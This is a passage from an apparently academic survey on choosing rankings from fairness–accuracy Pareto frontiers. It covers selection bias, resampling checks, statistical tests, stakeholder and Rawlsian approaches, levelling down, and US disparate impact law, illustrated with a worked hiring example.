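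In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) trained random forests with randomly chosen settings on 60% of the German credit data. They used another 20% to find the frontier of models undominated in precision and recall, then tested those models on the last 20%. On the test data, some of the selected models dominated others.

Each frontier was measured by its hypervolume, the area of the plane that its points dominate. Because a user might pick any of the selected models, this area was calculated twice on the test data. The optimistic version uses the selected models that no other selected model dominates, and the pessimistic version uses those that dominate no other selected model.

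| Settings tried | Area on the selection data | Pessimistic area on the test data | Optimistic area on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |

More searching always improves the frontier on the selection data, but the pessimistic area on the test data fell between 200 and 500 settings. The comparison between the forest and a linear model was also unstable. The linear model was clearly ahead after 50 settings and the forest after 200, but neither was clearly ahead after 100 or 500. The sizes of these effects will not carry over, because the experiment used a single split with only 200 test cases and measured neither rankings nor fairness. The mechanism still applies because it depends only on choosing and scoring with the same noisy data.

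Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, prove that with enough data, every truly Pareto-optimal model has a close match on the measured frontier. Even then, the measured frontier can also contain models that are far from optimal. Their result covers any set of objectives, including fairness, that an analyst can estimate reliably one at a time.

For example, bonuses of 0.16 and 0.29 give the same AUC, 0.8125, but parity gaps of 0.375 and 0. Suppose the two AUCs are also equal in the population. In a new sample, the ranking with the 0.16 bonus might by chance have one more correctly ordered pair than the other, and this small error in AUC would put it on the frontier despite its much larger parity gap. Filtering with a tolerance removes such points if the tolerance is at least as large as the error in the AUC differences.

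Súkeník and Lampert also prove a guarantee that holds for all weighted sums at once, so trying more weights does not weaken it. Because the guarantee allows for the largest measurement error of any model in the class, it is often too loose to separate neighbouring points.

### Checking how often each ranking survives

The analyst can reduce these problems by choosing the rankings and scoring them on different people:

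1. Divide the labelled cases that the model has not been trained on into a selection set and a test set, keeping the same mix of groups and outcomes in each.
2. Build the family and run the dominance filter on the selection set.
3. Measure the chosen rankings on the test set and report all of them, including any that another now dominates.
4. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. Measure every member of the family on this sample and filter again.
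5. Repeat step 4 a thousand times or so, and report how often each ranking survives.

Feurer and colleagues warn that dropping the dominated points in step 3 uses the test data to choose the frontier, which brings the selection bias back. It would also reward an analyst for submitting as many models as possible.

In step 4, the analyst must apply each new sample to all the rankings to preserve the correlation between them. If the data consist of many short lists, the analyst should draw whole lists, because candidates for the same vacancy compete with each other.

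Eight candidates are too few for proper resampling, but leaving out one at a time gives a rough idea of the sampling error. The table shows which bonuses remain after filtering when each candidate is left out in turn.

| Candidate left out | Surviving bonuses |
|---|---|
| a1 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.19 |
| a2 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.25 |
| a3 | 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.29 |
| a4 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| b1 | 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.25, 0.29, 0.32 |
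| b2 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.29 |
| b3 | 0.05, 0.29 |
| b4 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.19 |

The bonus of 0.05 survives in seven of the eight cases, 0.12 in six and 0.29 in five. Only 0.16 never survives. Leaving out a4 changes the results most, because a4 is the successful candidate whom the larger bonuses push down. Without a4, all the bonuses from 0.05 to 0.29 are equally accurate, so there is no trade-off between them.

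The bonus that gives parity also changes, from 0.29 with all eight candidates to 0.19 without a1, because group b then has one fewer strong rival to pass. An employer who announced 0.29 as the fair bonus based on this sample would be relying heavily on one candidate.

Survival shares can mislead when the grid of bonuses is fine. If an analyst tries bonuses such as 0.280, 0.281 and 0.282, each may survive in only a few samples, even though almost every sample has a surviving bonus near 0.28. Reporting shares for ranges of the bonus avoids this. The samples also all come from the same test set and reproduce whatever was unusual about it, so a share is not the probability that a ranking belongs to the true frontier.

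### One model with two curves

Most research on uncertainty in Pareto frontiers concerns yes-or-no decisions or prediction error. Its guarantees do not automatically cover rankings, because AUC and the parity gap average over overlapping pairs of individuals, whereas a classifier's accuracy averages over single individuals.

Sampling error can make one model look like two methods of different quality, as an example from classification shows. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, trained a model on the COMPAS reoffending data that takes the weight on fairness as an extra input, so a whole curve can be traced without retraining. They randomly split 2,000 held-out defendants into two parts and drew the model's curve on each. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve showed a clearly larger disparity than the other. A reader who didn't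 know that both curves came from the same model would have concluded that one method was worse.

The gap between the curves is unsurprising given the sample size. If each part held 1,000 people, each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of about ±0.04 at 95% confidence. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average without assuming anything about its distribution. It is as wide as the whole range in which the curves disagreed.

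Taufiq and colleagues therefore put a band around the best achievable curve. To find its upper edge, they take a model and calculate an accuracy it almost certainly reaches and a disparity it almost certainly does not exceed. Since this model exists, the smallest achievable disparity at that accuracy is almost certainly no larger than the calculated one. A poor model still gives a valid limit, but a loose one.

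The lower edge is harder to estimate, because measuring one model does not show how much fairer a better one could be. The procedure trains a few additional models separately and lowers the edge until none of them falls below it. Two were usually enough, and the additional models changed the edge for only 2 of 12 curves. The result is a plausible estimate rather than a guarantee, since an untried model might do better.

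A method's points above the band are probably suboptimal. Taufiq and colleagues tested several ways of making models fairer on four data sets of tables, images and text. They then repeated the comparison, allowing for sampling error in each competing method's own results.

| Method | Points judged suboptimal | After allowing for the method's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Training against an adversary that guesses the group | 45% | 20% |
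| Randomised thresholds, a post-processing method | 35% | 23% |
| Reductions, which reweight the errors repeatedly | 21% | 18% |
| Penalty based on smoothed score distributions | 3% | 0% |

More than half of the findings against adversarial training disappeared. The result for post-processing is less favourable than Cruz and Hardt's, though it concerns only one method applied to neural networks.

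The band also depends on reliable group records. When the researchers filled in missing group labels with a model that was less than 90% accurate, many of the measured curves fell outside the band. They corrected this by estimating the error on as few as 50 people whose group they knew and widening the band accordingly.

The reasoning behind the upper edge should also apply to rankings. An analyst can resample to find a lower limit for the AUC of a model in the family and an upper limit for its gap, then conclude that the achievable frontier is at least that good.

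### Testing whether a better model exists

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal test of the null hypothesis that an existing algorithm cannot be improved on accuracy for both groups and on fairness at the same time, and the result can matter in court.

Their procedure splits the data into a training set and a test set. The analyst can use any method to search for a better algorithm on the training set, then uses the test set to check whether its improvements are too large to be due to chance. The critical values come from the bootstrap described in step 4 above. The ordinary bootstrap can fail for absolute values when the true gap is zero, so Auerbach and colleagues proved a new result to show that their test remains valid.

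The result of a single split depends partly on luck, and an analyst who wants a particular answer could keep splitting the data until it appears. The procedure therefore repeats the split several times and takes the median p-value. To limit the risk of a false positive to 5%, the analyst declares an improvement only if the median is below 2.5%. Auerbach and colleagues prove that using the median makes the result harder to manipulate than using a single split.

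Researchers applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in an intensive care-management programme. They rejected the hypothesis that accuracy and fairness could not be improved together. Large gains in fairness were possible without losing accuracy, but the researchers could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without losing fairness.

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimate the whole frontier. They measure accuracy by each group's average loss and unfairness by the difference between the two losses. If algorithms can randomise their decisions, the set of achievable pairs of losses is convex, so it is fully described by how far it extends in each direction. Liu and Molinari estimate these distances and work out how the estimation errors behave in large samples. They can then test whether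 an existing algorithm lies on the frontier and whether removing an input such as race is optimal, and estimate how far the algorithm is from the fairest point.

A family of single rankings does not form a convex set, as the bonus of 0.12 showed, so this approach does not apply to it directly. The approach fits the frontier for mixtures of rankings better, though none of these papers gives the large-sample theory for that case. Auerbach and colleagues' sample split is easier to adapt. An employer could choose a bonus on one half of the data and test it against the unadjusted ranking on the other.

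### Small samples and uneven errors

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, ask how much a designer loses by having a fixed number of people from each group instead of the plentiful data that large-sample theory assumes. They study linear models that predict a number, with one model serving two groups. The designer chooses how much weight to give each group's error, then estimates the best model for that weighting.

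Limited data can increase one group's error and decrease the other's, even when the weighted total hardly rises. The designer then gets a different balance from the one intended.

The researchers also work out how to divide sampling between the groups. If the designer already knows how the applicants' characteristics are distributed, as a lender with many applications but few repayment records might, it should collect more outcomes from the group that has more weight and more variable data. If the distributions are unknown and the groups differ sharply in what predicts the outcome, it should collect similar numbers from each. A further bound covers every point on the frontier at once, but it tightens only with the square roots of both groups' sample sizes, so a small group can keep the whole frontier uncertain. These results concern prediction error, and the researchers extend some of them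 to models such as logistic regression, but not to rankings.

### Missing outcomes and soft labels

A larger sample does not help when outcomes are not missing at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies decisions such as loans and bail, where outcomes are observed only for people who were accepted or released.

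One approach assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with a visible outcome are no different from the rest. The analyst can then weight each visible outcome by one divided by its chance of being visible. If a lender accepted a quarter of the applicants of some type, each accepted applicant counts four times. The weighting fails for any type the lender never accepted, and the assumption may be wrong if loan officers used information missing from the records.

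The other approach makes no assumption about who was selected. It checks whether any possible way of filling in the missing outcomes would put the existing algorithm on the frontier. If none would, Liu and colleagues construct a single alternative that improves accuracy for both groups without worsening fairness, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result holds only when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal acceptance rates. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data.

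Soft labels address a different source of noise. A soft label gives a person's probability of success instead of the recorded outcome. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying might still default, and an ordinary label records only the default. Sharma and colleagues use only soft labels and group membership to estimate the best trade-off a classifier can achieve, without training one.

Like the check on a ranking family, the procedure uses two separate sets of people. It estimates each group's acceptance thresholds on the first set and measures the resulting error and unfairness on the second. The bias from estimating the thresholds shrinks as the first set grows.

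The estimated frontier's weak point is the source of its probabilities. On the Adult income data, Sharma and colleagues took them from a logistic regression model, and the resulting curve still lay below those of all the competing methods, as a limit should. But if the model underestimates one group's chances, the estimated frontier will carry the same error, and more data would make the curve look more certain without correcting it.

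## Choosing one ranking from the frontier

Suppose the employer in the example has filtered its eight bonuses and set aside any that the law forbids, leaving 0.05, 0.12 and 0.29. It has to use one of them for its next vacancy. If the labels are sound, the filter gives no grounds for rejecting any of the three, so the employer needs some other reason to prefer one.

### What the frontier settles

An employer who cares only about AUC and the parity gap has no reason to use any of the five dominated rankings, including the unadjusted model. No bonus in this family gives an AUC of 0.90 with a gap below 0.75, so a manager who wants an AUC of 0.90 and a gap of at most 0.10 would have to give up one of those targets or look for another kind of adjustment. The trade-off for each step is also known, such as 0.17 of AUC per unit of gap when moving directly from a gap of 0.05 to one of 0.29.

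Whether 0.17 is an acceptable loss depends on how much harm a bad hire does, how much an applicant loses by being passed over, and what the employer owes each of them. The chart shows none of this, so two managers could agree on every number and still choose different bonuses.

### Reasonable rules that disagree

An employer might try to avoid the argument by adopting a rule before seeing the data. Three sensible rules pick three different bonuses.

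| Rule | Bonus chosen |
|---|---|
| Require an AUC of at least 0.90, then take the smallest gap | 0.05 |
| Rescale both measures over the survivors and take the ranking nearest to the ideal point | 0.12 |
| Take the highest value of AUC minus the gap (λ = 1) | 0.29 |

An accuracy floor is easy to explain and audit, but the ranking it selects depends on where the employer sets it. A floor of 0.85 selects 0.12, and a floor of 0.80 selects 0.29.

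Setting λ to 1 gives strong preference to parity, although it looks neutral because it counts both measures equally. AUC runs from 0.5 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one, so reducing the parity gap by 0.5 would make up for a fall from a perfect ranking to a random one, and few employers would state their preference in those terms.

The nearest-to-ideal rule chooses the ranking closest to an ideal point, without an explicit weight. That point combines the best AUC among the survivors, 0.9375, with the smallest gap, 0, and no single ranking achieves both. The analyst divides each ranking's shortfall on each measure by that measure's range, then calculates the straight-line distance from the scaled shortfalls. The bonus of 0.12 has scaled shortfalls of 0.5 on AUC and 0.83 on the gap, which give a distance of 0.97. The bonuses at the two ends each have a scaled shortfall of 1 on one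 measure and 0 on the other, which gives a distance of 1.00. The ends of any frontier tie in this way, so the rule has a built-in leaning towards compromise.

The result also depends on which rankings set the ranges. The table gives the distances when dominated rankings help to set them.

| Rankings used for rescaling | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.29 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three survivors | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
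| The survivors and the unadjusted model | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| All eight bonuses | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The bonus of 0.32 is worse than 0.29 on both measures, but including it doubles the range of AUC. This halves every rescaled loss of AUC and moves the choice to 0.29. An employer could therefore get any of the three answers by choosing which dominated rankings to include. Rescaling after filtering, or fixing the ranges in advance, prevents this. The rule still isn't neutral, because dividing by the range treats the full range of one measure as worth the full range of the other.

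Some people can put their priorities in order but can't assign them weights. Hsu and colleagues designed their post-processor for users with a partial ordering of the fairness measures, who can then look at the available trade-offs. An ordering is enough to choose an end of the frontier, which is 0.05 if accuracy always comes first and 0.29 if parity does. An employer who wants a point between them has to say how much accuracy it would give up for more parity.

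It often helps to replace the two measures with the decisions the employer will make. The table shows how many interviewees did well, and how many came from group b, for different numbers of interviews.

| Interviews | Bonus 0.05 | Bonus 0.12 | Bonus 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 did well, 1 from b | 3 did well, 1 from b | 3 did well, 2 from b |
| 5 | 4 did well, 1 from b | 3 did well, 2 from b | 3 did well, 3 from b |
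| 6 | 4 did well, 2 from b | 4 did well, 2 from b | 3 did well, 3 from b |

With four interviews, the bonus of 0.29 brings in one more person from group b and loses no successful candidate, so there is no trade-off, but the trade-off returns with five. An employer who knows how many people it will interview can partly settle which ranking to choose by comparing the rankings at that number, although eight candidates are far too few to generalise from.

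### Distance to Pareto Frontier

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) propose scoring each system by its distance from a chosen point on a frontier of fairness and relevance. Fairness means spreading recommendations evenly over individual items, and relevance means recommending items that users turned out to like.

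Their frontier does not come from the systems under comparison. An algorithm builds it from the held-out test data, which record what each user actually chose:

1. Give every user the most relevant list possible. Where a user liked more items than the list can hold, or fewer, use the items that other users' lists have shown least.
2. Find the item that appears in the most lists and replace it in one user's list with an item that nobody has been shown or, failing that, with the least-shown item. Start with users who have the popular item in last place, where losing it matters least.
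3. Sort the list by relevance again and record both scores.
4. Repeat until the recommendations are spread as evenly as the number of places allows, then keep the best fairness score for each level of relevance.

Each point on this frontier is a set of lists that somebody could have produced, whereas an ideal point may combine scores that no set of lists achieves together. But producing the lists on the frontier would require knowing the users' choices in advance. The frontier is therefore an upper bound, like the best of all 40,320 orders of the eight candidates.

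The analyst then chooses a setting α between 0 and 1, which determines a reference point on the frontier. The distance along the frontier from its most relevant end to this point is as close as possible to α times the frontier's total length. The reference point is the most relevant end at α = 0, the midpoint at α = 0.5, and the fairest end at α = 1. The best system is the one whose relevance and fairness scores have the smallest straight-line distance to the reference point.

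The following example has a midpoint of 0.766 on both measures.

| System | Relevance | Fairness | Average | Distance to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.582 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.376 |

Averaging selects A, which is very fair but recommends little that users want. Minimising the distance selects C because squaring the shortfalls penalises one large shortfall more than two moderate ones.

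The distance is flawed because it penalizes systems that are fairer than the reference point, such as System A. If A's fairness fell from 0.90 to 0.766 and nothing else changed, its distance would shrink from 0.582 to 0.566. A dominated system can therefore score better than the one that dominates it, so an analyst should run the dominance filter first.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, tested the approach on six public data sets with between about 1,000 and 90,000 users. They trained four recommenders and used each alone and with each of three re-ranking methods, giving sixteen systems per data set. The most relevant system was not the fairest on any data set. The system nearest to the midpoint was never the most relevant, and half the time it was not the fairest either.

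They also compared the method with a simple average of relevance and fairness, using twelve pairs of measures. To control how far relevance varied, they repeated the comparison with eleven artificial recommenders, whose lists ranged from perfectly relevant to entirely irrelevant. The table shows how often the average and the distance gave different winners.

| Data set | Trained systems | Artificial systems |
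|---|---|---|
| Lastfm (music) | 58% | 100% |
| Amazon (beauty products) | 0% | 100% |
| QK-video (videos) | 8% | 17% |
| Jester (jokes) | 50% | 33% |
| ML-10M (films) | 33% | 92% |
| ML-20M (films) | 25% | 100% |
| All | 29% | 74% |

When two measures are averaged, the one that varies more has more influence on the ranking. The trained systems usually had low, similar relevance scores but widely varying fairness scores, so averaging mostly rewarded fairness. The two methods agreed where every system was about equally poor at relevance, as on the Amazon data.

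These figures show that the choice of method matters, but not that the distance is right, since nobody has an independent measure of the correct balance. Rampisela and colleagues also compared both methods with simple counts of relevant items and of distinct items recommended. On four of the six data sets, the average followed one of these counts more closely than the distance did. They read this as a sign that the average is more lopsided, but the margins were often small.

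The frontier seems accurate. On 100 samples from each data set, small enough to check every possibility, it exactly matched the true frontier at least 93% of the time. Building it took about fourteen hours for the largest test set, but calculating only six of its points gave nearly the same ordering of systems.

Changing α barely affected the results on the Amazon, video and joke data, either because the frontier was very short or because the systems hardly differed in relevance. On the other datasets, it changed which system came first. Rampisela and colleagues suggest trying many values of α and choosing the one at which the combined ordering agrees about equally with the orderings by relevance and by fairness. On the music and film data, that value was usually between 0.3 and 0.4, below the midpoint.

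That advice assumes that relevance and fairness deserve equal influence, which is a value judgement. Choosing any other α is one too, and the meaning of α changes with the measures, because the length of the frontier depends on their units. In the hiring example, the frontier over all possible orders has only two points, one with an AUC of 1 and a gap of 0.125, and one with an AUC of 0.9375 and no gap. The ranking with a bonus of 0.29 is nearest to both points, so it is the choice at every α. This is largely because the gap varies by 0.75 across the three remaining rankings, while AUC varies by only 0.125.

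### Putting the frontier in front of the people concerned

If no formula can supply the weight, people have to, and the question becomes who they are and what they need to know. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, divide the decision into six value choices:

- what the decision-maker gains or loses from each decision
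- what the people subject to the decision gain or lose
- which groups to compare
- which members of those groups have an equal claim, such as everyone who would repay a loan
- what a just distribution looks like, for instance equality or the best possible result for the worst-off group
- how far to pursue fairness when it conflicts with the decision-maker's interests

The first five choices define the two axes, and the frontier then shows stakeholders what the sixth involves. In an illustration with the German credit data, a bank charges 10% interest and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults, so it profits only from applicants with at least a 91% chance of repaying. For applicants, a repaid loan is worth +10, a default −5, and a refusal −1 if they would have repaid and 0 otherwise. With these values, applicants are better off on average getting the loan if their chance of repaying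 is above 31%. The bank's and applicants' interests therefore conflict when the chance of repaying is between 31% and 91%.

The imagined representatives decide to compare women and men who would repay, and to judge each rule by the average benefit of whichever group does worse. Hertweck and colleagues tried 40,804 combinations of thresholds, of which 35 lay on the frontier. Most of those 35 would have lost the bank money. A few of the profitable ones scored high on both profit and fairness. Moving further towards profit would have reduced fairness a lot for a small gain, so the stakeholders might reasonably choose one of these few.

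Hertweck and colleagues say they have no principled way to set the final trade-off. The choice reflects how strongly the people consulted care about fairness and how much they dislike losing profit. A bank with lawyers and a veto could outweigh a few invited representatives, and the outcome would then reflect their relative power. One could reply that the same imbalance exists without any discussion of values, because a developer who skips the questions still answers them by default. Discussion at least rules out dominated options and leaves a record that others can challenge. But the lending discussion is hypothetical, and Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that they have only sketched how to elicit such judgements from real stakeholders.

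Asking the public does not yield a single exchange rate between fairness and accuracy either. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer et al., 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States, each assigned to one of four settings (health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages). One question offered four systems, in effect four points on a frontier, ranging from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect.

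The trade-offs people accepted depended on the setting, the stakes and the sensitivity of the information, so an employer cannot reuse a weight that the public endorses for mortgages. The answers are also hypothetical, and hair colour lacks the history that makes race and sex serious matters, so people might accept less bias if the question were about race or sex.

### A principle for the choice

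Some philosophers think that consulting people's preferences is not enough, because those affected are owed reasons. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, argues that calculating a Pareto frontier is very useful for identifying the options but does not determine which one to choose. A theory should pick an option and explain why it is the right one.

Michele Loi and Markus Christen earlier proposed scoring each algorithm on six moral principles and weighting each principle by the probability that it is true. Buijsman objects that nobody has a principled way to set those weights, and that choosing between abstract principles may be harder than choosing between, say, wrongly refusing and wrongly granting a loan.

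The alternative is to commit to one theory and work out what it requires. Buijsman uses John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Applied to a frontier, it recommends the option that gives the worst-off group the highest absolute welfare, whatever the gap between the groups.

In a study of US mortgage applications, a model trained for fairness reduced the difference in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.46 percentage points. The number of loans to Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, while the average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, so total lending to them rose from roughly $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But the overall rate of false positives (approvals of people who could not afford the loan) rose by 362%.

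The fairer model is clearly better on the parity gap. Under the difference principle, its loss of accuracy is justified if the benefit of the additional good loans exceeds the harm of the additional defaults; otherwise, the more accurate model is also the more just one. The study did not report how many of the new borrowers could not afford their loans, so Buijsman can only say that a net loss for Black applicants seems plausible.

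The principle can also favour a less accurate model. A cancer test that is 99% accurate for rich patients and no better than chance for poor ones would be unacceptable, even if it gave more correct diagnoses in total than a test whose accuracy was more similar for the two groups.

Hiring falls under a different part of Rawls's theory. Jobs give access to positions in society, so people should have equal opportunities to get them. Buijsman concludes that parity measures suit such cases and that some loss of accuracy is acceptable. This suggests that the employer in the example should choose 0.29. Buijsman does not specify how large a loss would be too much, and advises checking that the group meant to benefit ends up better off.

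Critics can object that Rawls was describing a just society, not a company's software. Buijsman replies that companies are part of society, and a society cannot satisfy these principles if only its government follows them. A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how an algorithm will affect the welfare of the worst off, and no single measure of welfare fits loans, health and jobs. Buijsman accepts this, but argues that an uncertain estimate of their welfare is a better basis for a decision than a precise figure for something else. The argument also persuades only those who accept Rawls. Buijsman says that other theories would give other answers and hopes that their supporters will work out those answers in the same detail.

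### Whether there is a trade-off to make

Some researchers reject the premise that accuracy and fairness conflict. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, research on fair machine learning usually presumes this conflict by setting out to maximise accuracy subject to a limit on the differences between groups. The argument for a conflict is that real models make mistakes, and the most accurate model will often make more of them for one group. If nobody can improve the model for that group, the only way to equalise the error rates is to make more mistakes for the other.

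Critics object to treating the frontier as fixed. Better data about the badly served group can sometimes improve both fairness and accuracy, but someone who assumes the frontier cannot move may never look for that data. Participants surveyed by Bosri and colleagues also tended to see an unfair result as an inaccurate one.

A defender of frontiers can reply that the method does not assume that accuracy and fairness conflict. When they agree, the frontier shrinks to one point, as it did in the example with the cross-group gap. A. Feder Cooper and Ellen Abrams pointed out in 2021 that the two goals do not always conflict, and Hertweck and colleagues make a similar concession to them. They write that if the decision-maker's main aim is fairness, the first five value choices still matter but the sixth no longer applies.

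In the recommender study, the frontier on the joke and video data came close to the best possible score on both measures at once for most pairs of measures, so fair lists can also be relevant. But the frontier was built with knowledge of what users would choose, and the trained systems on the video data had very low relevance throughout. An operator who has only today's model may therefore still face a trade-off that is avoidable in principle.

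The critics' point applies most to post-processing, because the whole family starts from one finished model, including its mistakes. A better model might make the choice easier. Before arguing over 0.05 and 0.29, the employer in the example could ask why the model ranked a3 above a4, a mistake that no bonus can correct.

### People with nearly the same score

A ranking's position on the frontier also doesn't show how the ranking affects particular people. In the example, a4 scored 0.60 and b1 scored 0.62, and both did well. With a bonus of 0.29, b1 ranks first and a4 seventh.

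The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* considers the smallest adjustment to a model's scores that makes them independent of group. If the original scores differ between groups, this adjustment has to use group membership, so some people with the same original score but from different groups will unavoidably receive different adjusted scores. This violates individual fairness, which requires similar people to be treated similarly.

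The usual reply is that individual fairness depends on how one measures similarity. If the model underrates members of group b, then b1 and a4 are not alike, and treating equal scores equally would preserve the model's error. The review accepts that individual fairness can perpetuate inequality when its measure of similarity is biased. But if the scores mean the same thing in both groups, a4 has a valid complaint that the parity gap does not reflect.

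Randomised methods add differences within a group. Hsu and colleagues' method moves people between score bins by a random draw, so two members of the same group with identical scores can end up in different places. It offers some protection because the operator can limit how many bins anyone moves, set a minimum chance of staying in the same bin, and tell each applicant the odds before the draw.

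### Closing a gap by doing worse

The gap between groups can shrink without anyone being better off. Suppose an analyst measures unfairness as the difference between the AUCs within the two groups. In the example, the model orders two of the three positive–negative pairs in group a correctly and all three in group b. Swapping b1 and b2 closes the gap by lowering group b's AUC to 2/3, with no improvement for group a.

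Philosophers call this levelling down. Group bonuses can't make that swap, but they can level down in other ways. For each model on the frontier, the table shows how likely a successful member of each group is to outrank a random unsuccessful candidate.

| Bonus | Group a's successes | Group b's successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Larger bonuses don't help group b by this measure, because b1 already outranks everyone who did badly. They only reduce the chances of group a's successful members. A rule that maximises the result for the worse-off group, one of the patterns of justice that Hertweck and colleagues discuss, would select 0.05 here. An employer looking only at the parity gap would see steady improvement. Reporting each group's own figure beside the gap takes one more column and shows that group b's result stays the same while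 group a's falls.

### Groups within groups

A ranking can treat two groups evenly and still treat subgroups within them unevenly. At a bonus of 0.29, group b leads in exactly half of the sixteen mixed pairs. Suppose b1 and b2 are men and b3 and b4 are women. The men lead in six of their eight pairs with group a's members, and the women lead in two of their eight. If b1 and b4 were the men instead, each sex would lead in four of its eight pairs, and the ranking would look fair to both the groups and the subgroups.

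An operator can satisfy a fairness rule about broad groups by promoting whichever members of those groups suit it, a practice researchers call fairness gerrymandering. To counter this, Hertweck and colleagues compare only groups whose defining features plausibly cause inequality in the setting at hand. If both race and sex do, every combination of the two counts as a group. They present this as a practical rule that makes gerrymandering harder but is not guaranteed to prevent it.

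The alternative is to check every subgroup that a computer can identify efficiently. That leaves less room for manipulation, but people find it hard to judge the moral importance of differences between thousands of tiny groups. Many of those differences would also be sampling noise. An employer with a few hundred applicants can probably check only a few combinations reliably, and should choose them before seeing the results.

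### What happens afterwards

The frontier shows fairness and accuracy at one moment, and a choice that looks fair then can do harm later. Buijsman describes a bank that wants to widen access to credit and uses a published decision tree to select a fairness measure. The tree leads it to equal approval rates for both groups. Yet simulations that Lydia Liu and co-authors published in 2018 show that this policy can leave the group it is meant to help poorer in the long run, because the bank equalises the rates by granting loans that some borrowers cannot repay, and they default.

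Conversely, the difference principle can justify a policy that leaves the worst-off group behind at first if the group eventually ends up better off than under any alternative.

These simulations concern lending, and their lesson may be weaker for hiring. At a bonus of 0.29, b2 reaches the top four and gets an interview, although b2 is labeled as having later done badly. An unsuccessful interview takes up an applicant's afternoon, whereas a default can damage a credit record for years. If the employer hires from the list without an interview, b2 may lose a job that was going well elsewhere. To find out which of these happens, the employer has to track how the people it hires under the new bonus do, since the labels it used to draw the frontier come from decisions it made under the old rules.

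## Dominated models in discrimination law

Under US discrimination law, the employer in the example can lose a lawsuit for keeping a ranking when a less discriminatory one would serve it equally well. It can also lose one for closing the gap by giving extra points to one race or sex.

### Three steps in court

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It forbids disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of such a trait. Since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., it has also covered disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others without good reason. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was closely related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants at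 a higher rate than white applicants.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Under section 2000e-2(k) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, a case runs as follows:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative practice exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

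Lawyers call the practice in step 3 a less discriminatory alternative. The statute does not define it but refers to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court ruling that Congress partly overrode. The usual reading is that the alternative must serve the employer equally well with less disparity. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) adds the words "an equally effective" in square brackets when it summarises step 3, because the statute does not contain them.

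The steps of a disparate impact case fit the accuracy–fairness plane closely, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). The plaintiff's statistics establish how unfair the disputed model is, and the employer's defence establishes how well it performs. The plaintiff then has to show that some fairer model performs no worse. Such a model dominates the disputed one.

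The parties to a discrimination case choose the axes on which models are compared. Plaintiffs usually measure disparity by selection rates, the share of each group selected. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline from 1978, a practice has a disparate impact if one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. The employer chooses the measure of performance when it defends the practice.

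Suppose the employer interviews the top four candidates in the unadjusted ranking. It selects 75% of group a and 25% of group b, so group b's selection rate is one-third of group a's, far below the four-fifths threshold. Three of the four interviewees did well. With a bonus of 0.29, each group gets two interviews, and three of the four interviewees still did well. The plaintiff has therefore found an alternative if the employer's purpose is to interview people who will succeed, but not if its purpose is to put the whole list in the right order, because the bonus lowers AUC from 0.875 to 0.8125.

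### Why better numbers are not enough

A dominance filter compares only measured results. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a court cannot rely on measured results alone. Suppose a lender builds a model on past applicants, and a plaintiff later obtains the records of everyone the model judged. The plaintiff can write a rule that approves exactly the past applicants who repaid, and also approves every later applicant. No lender could use this rule, even though it is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data.

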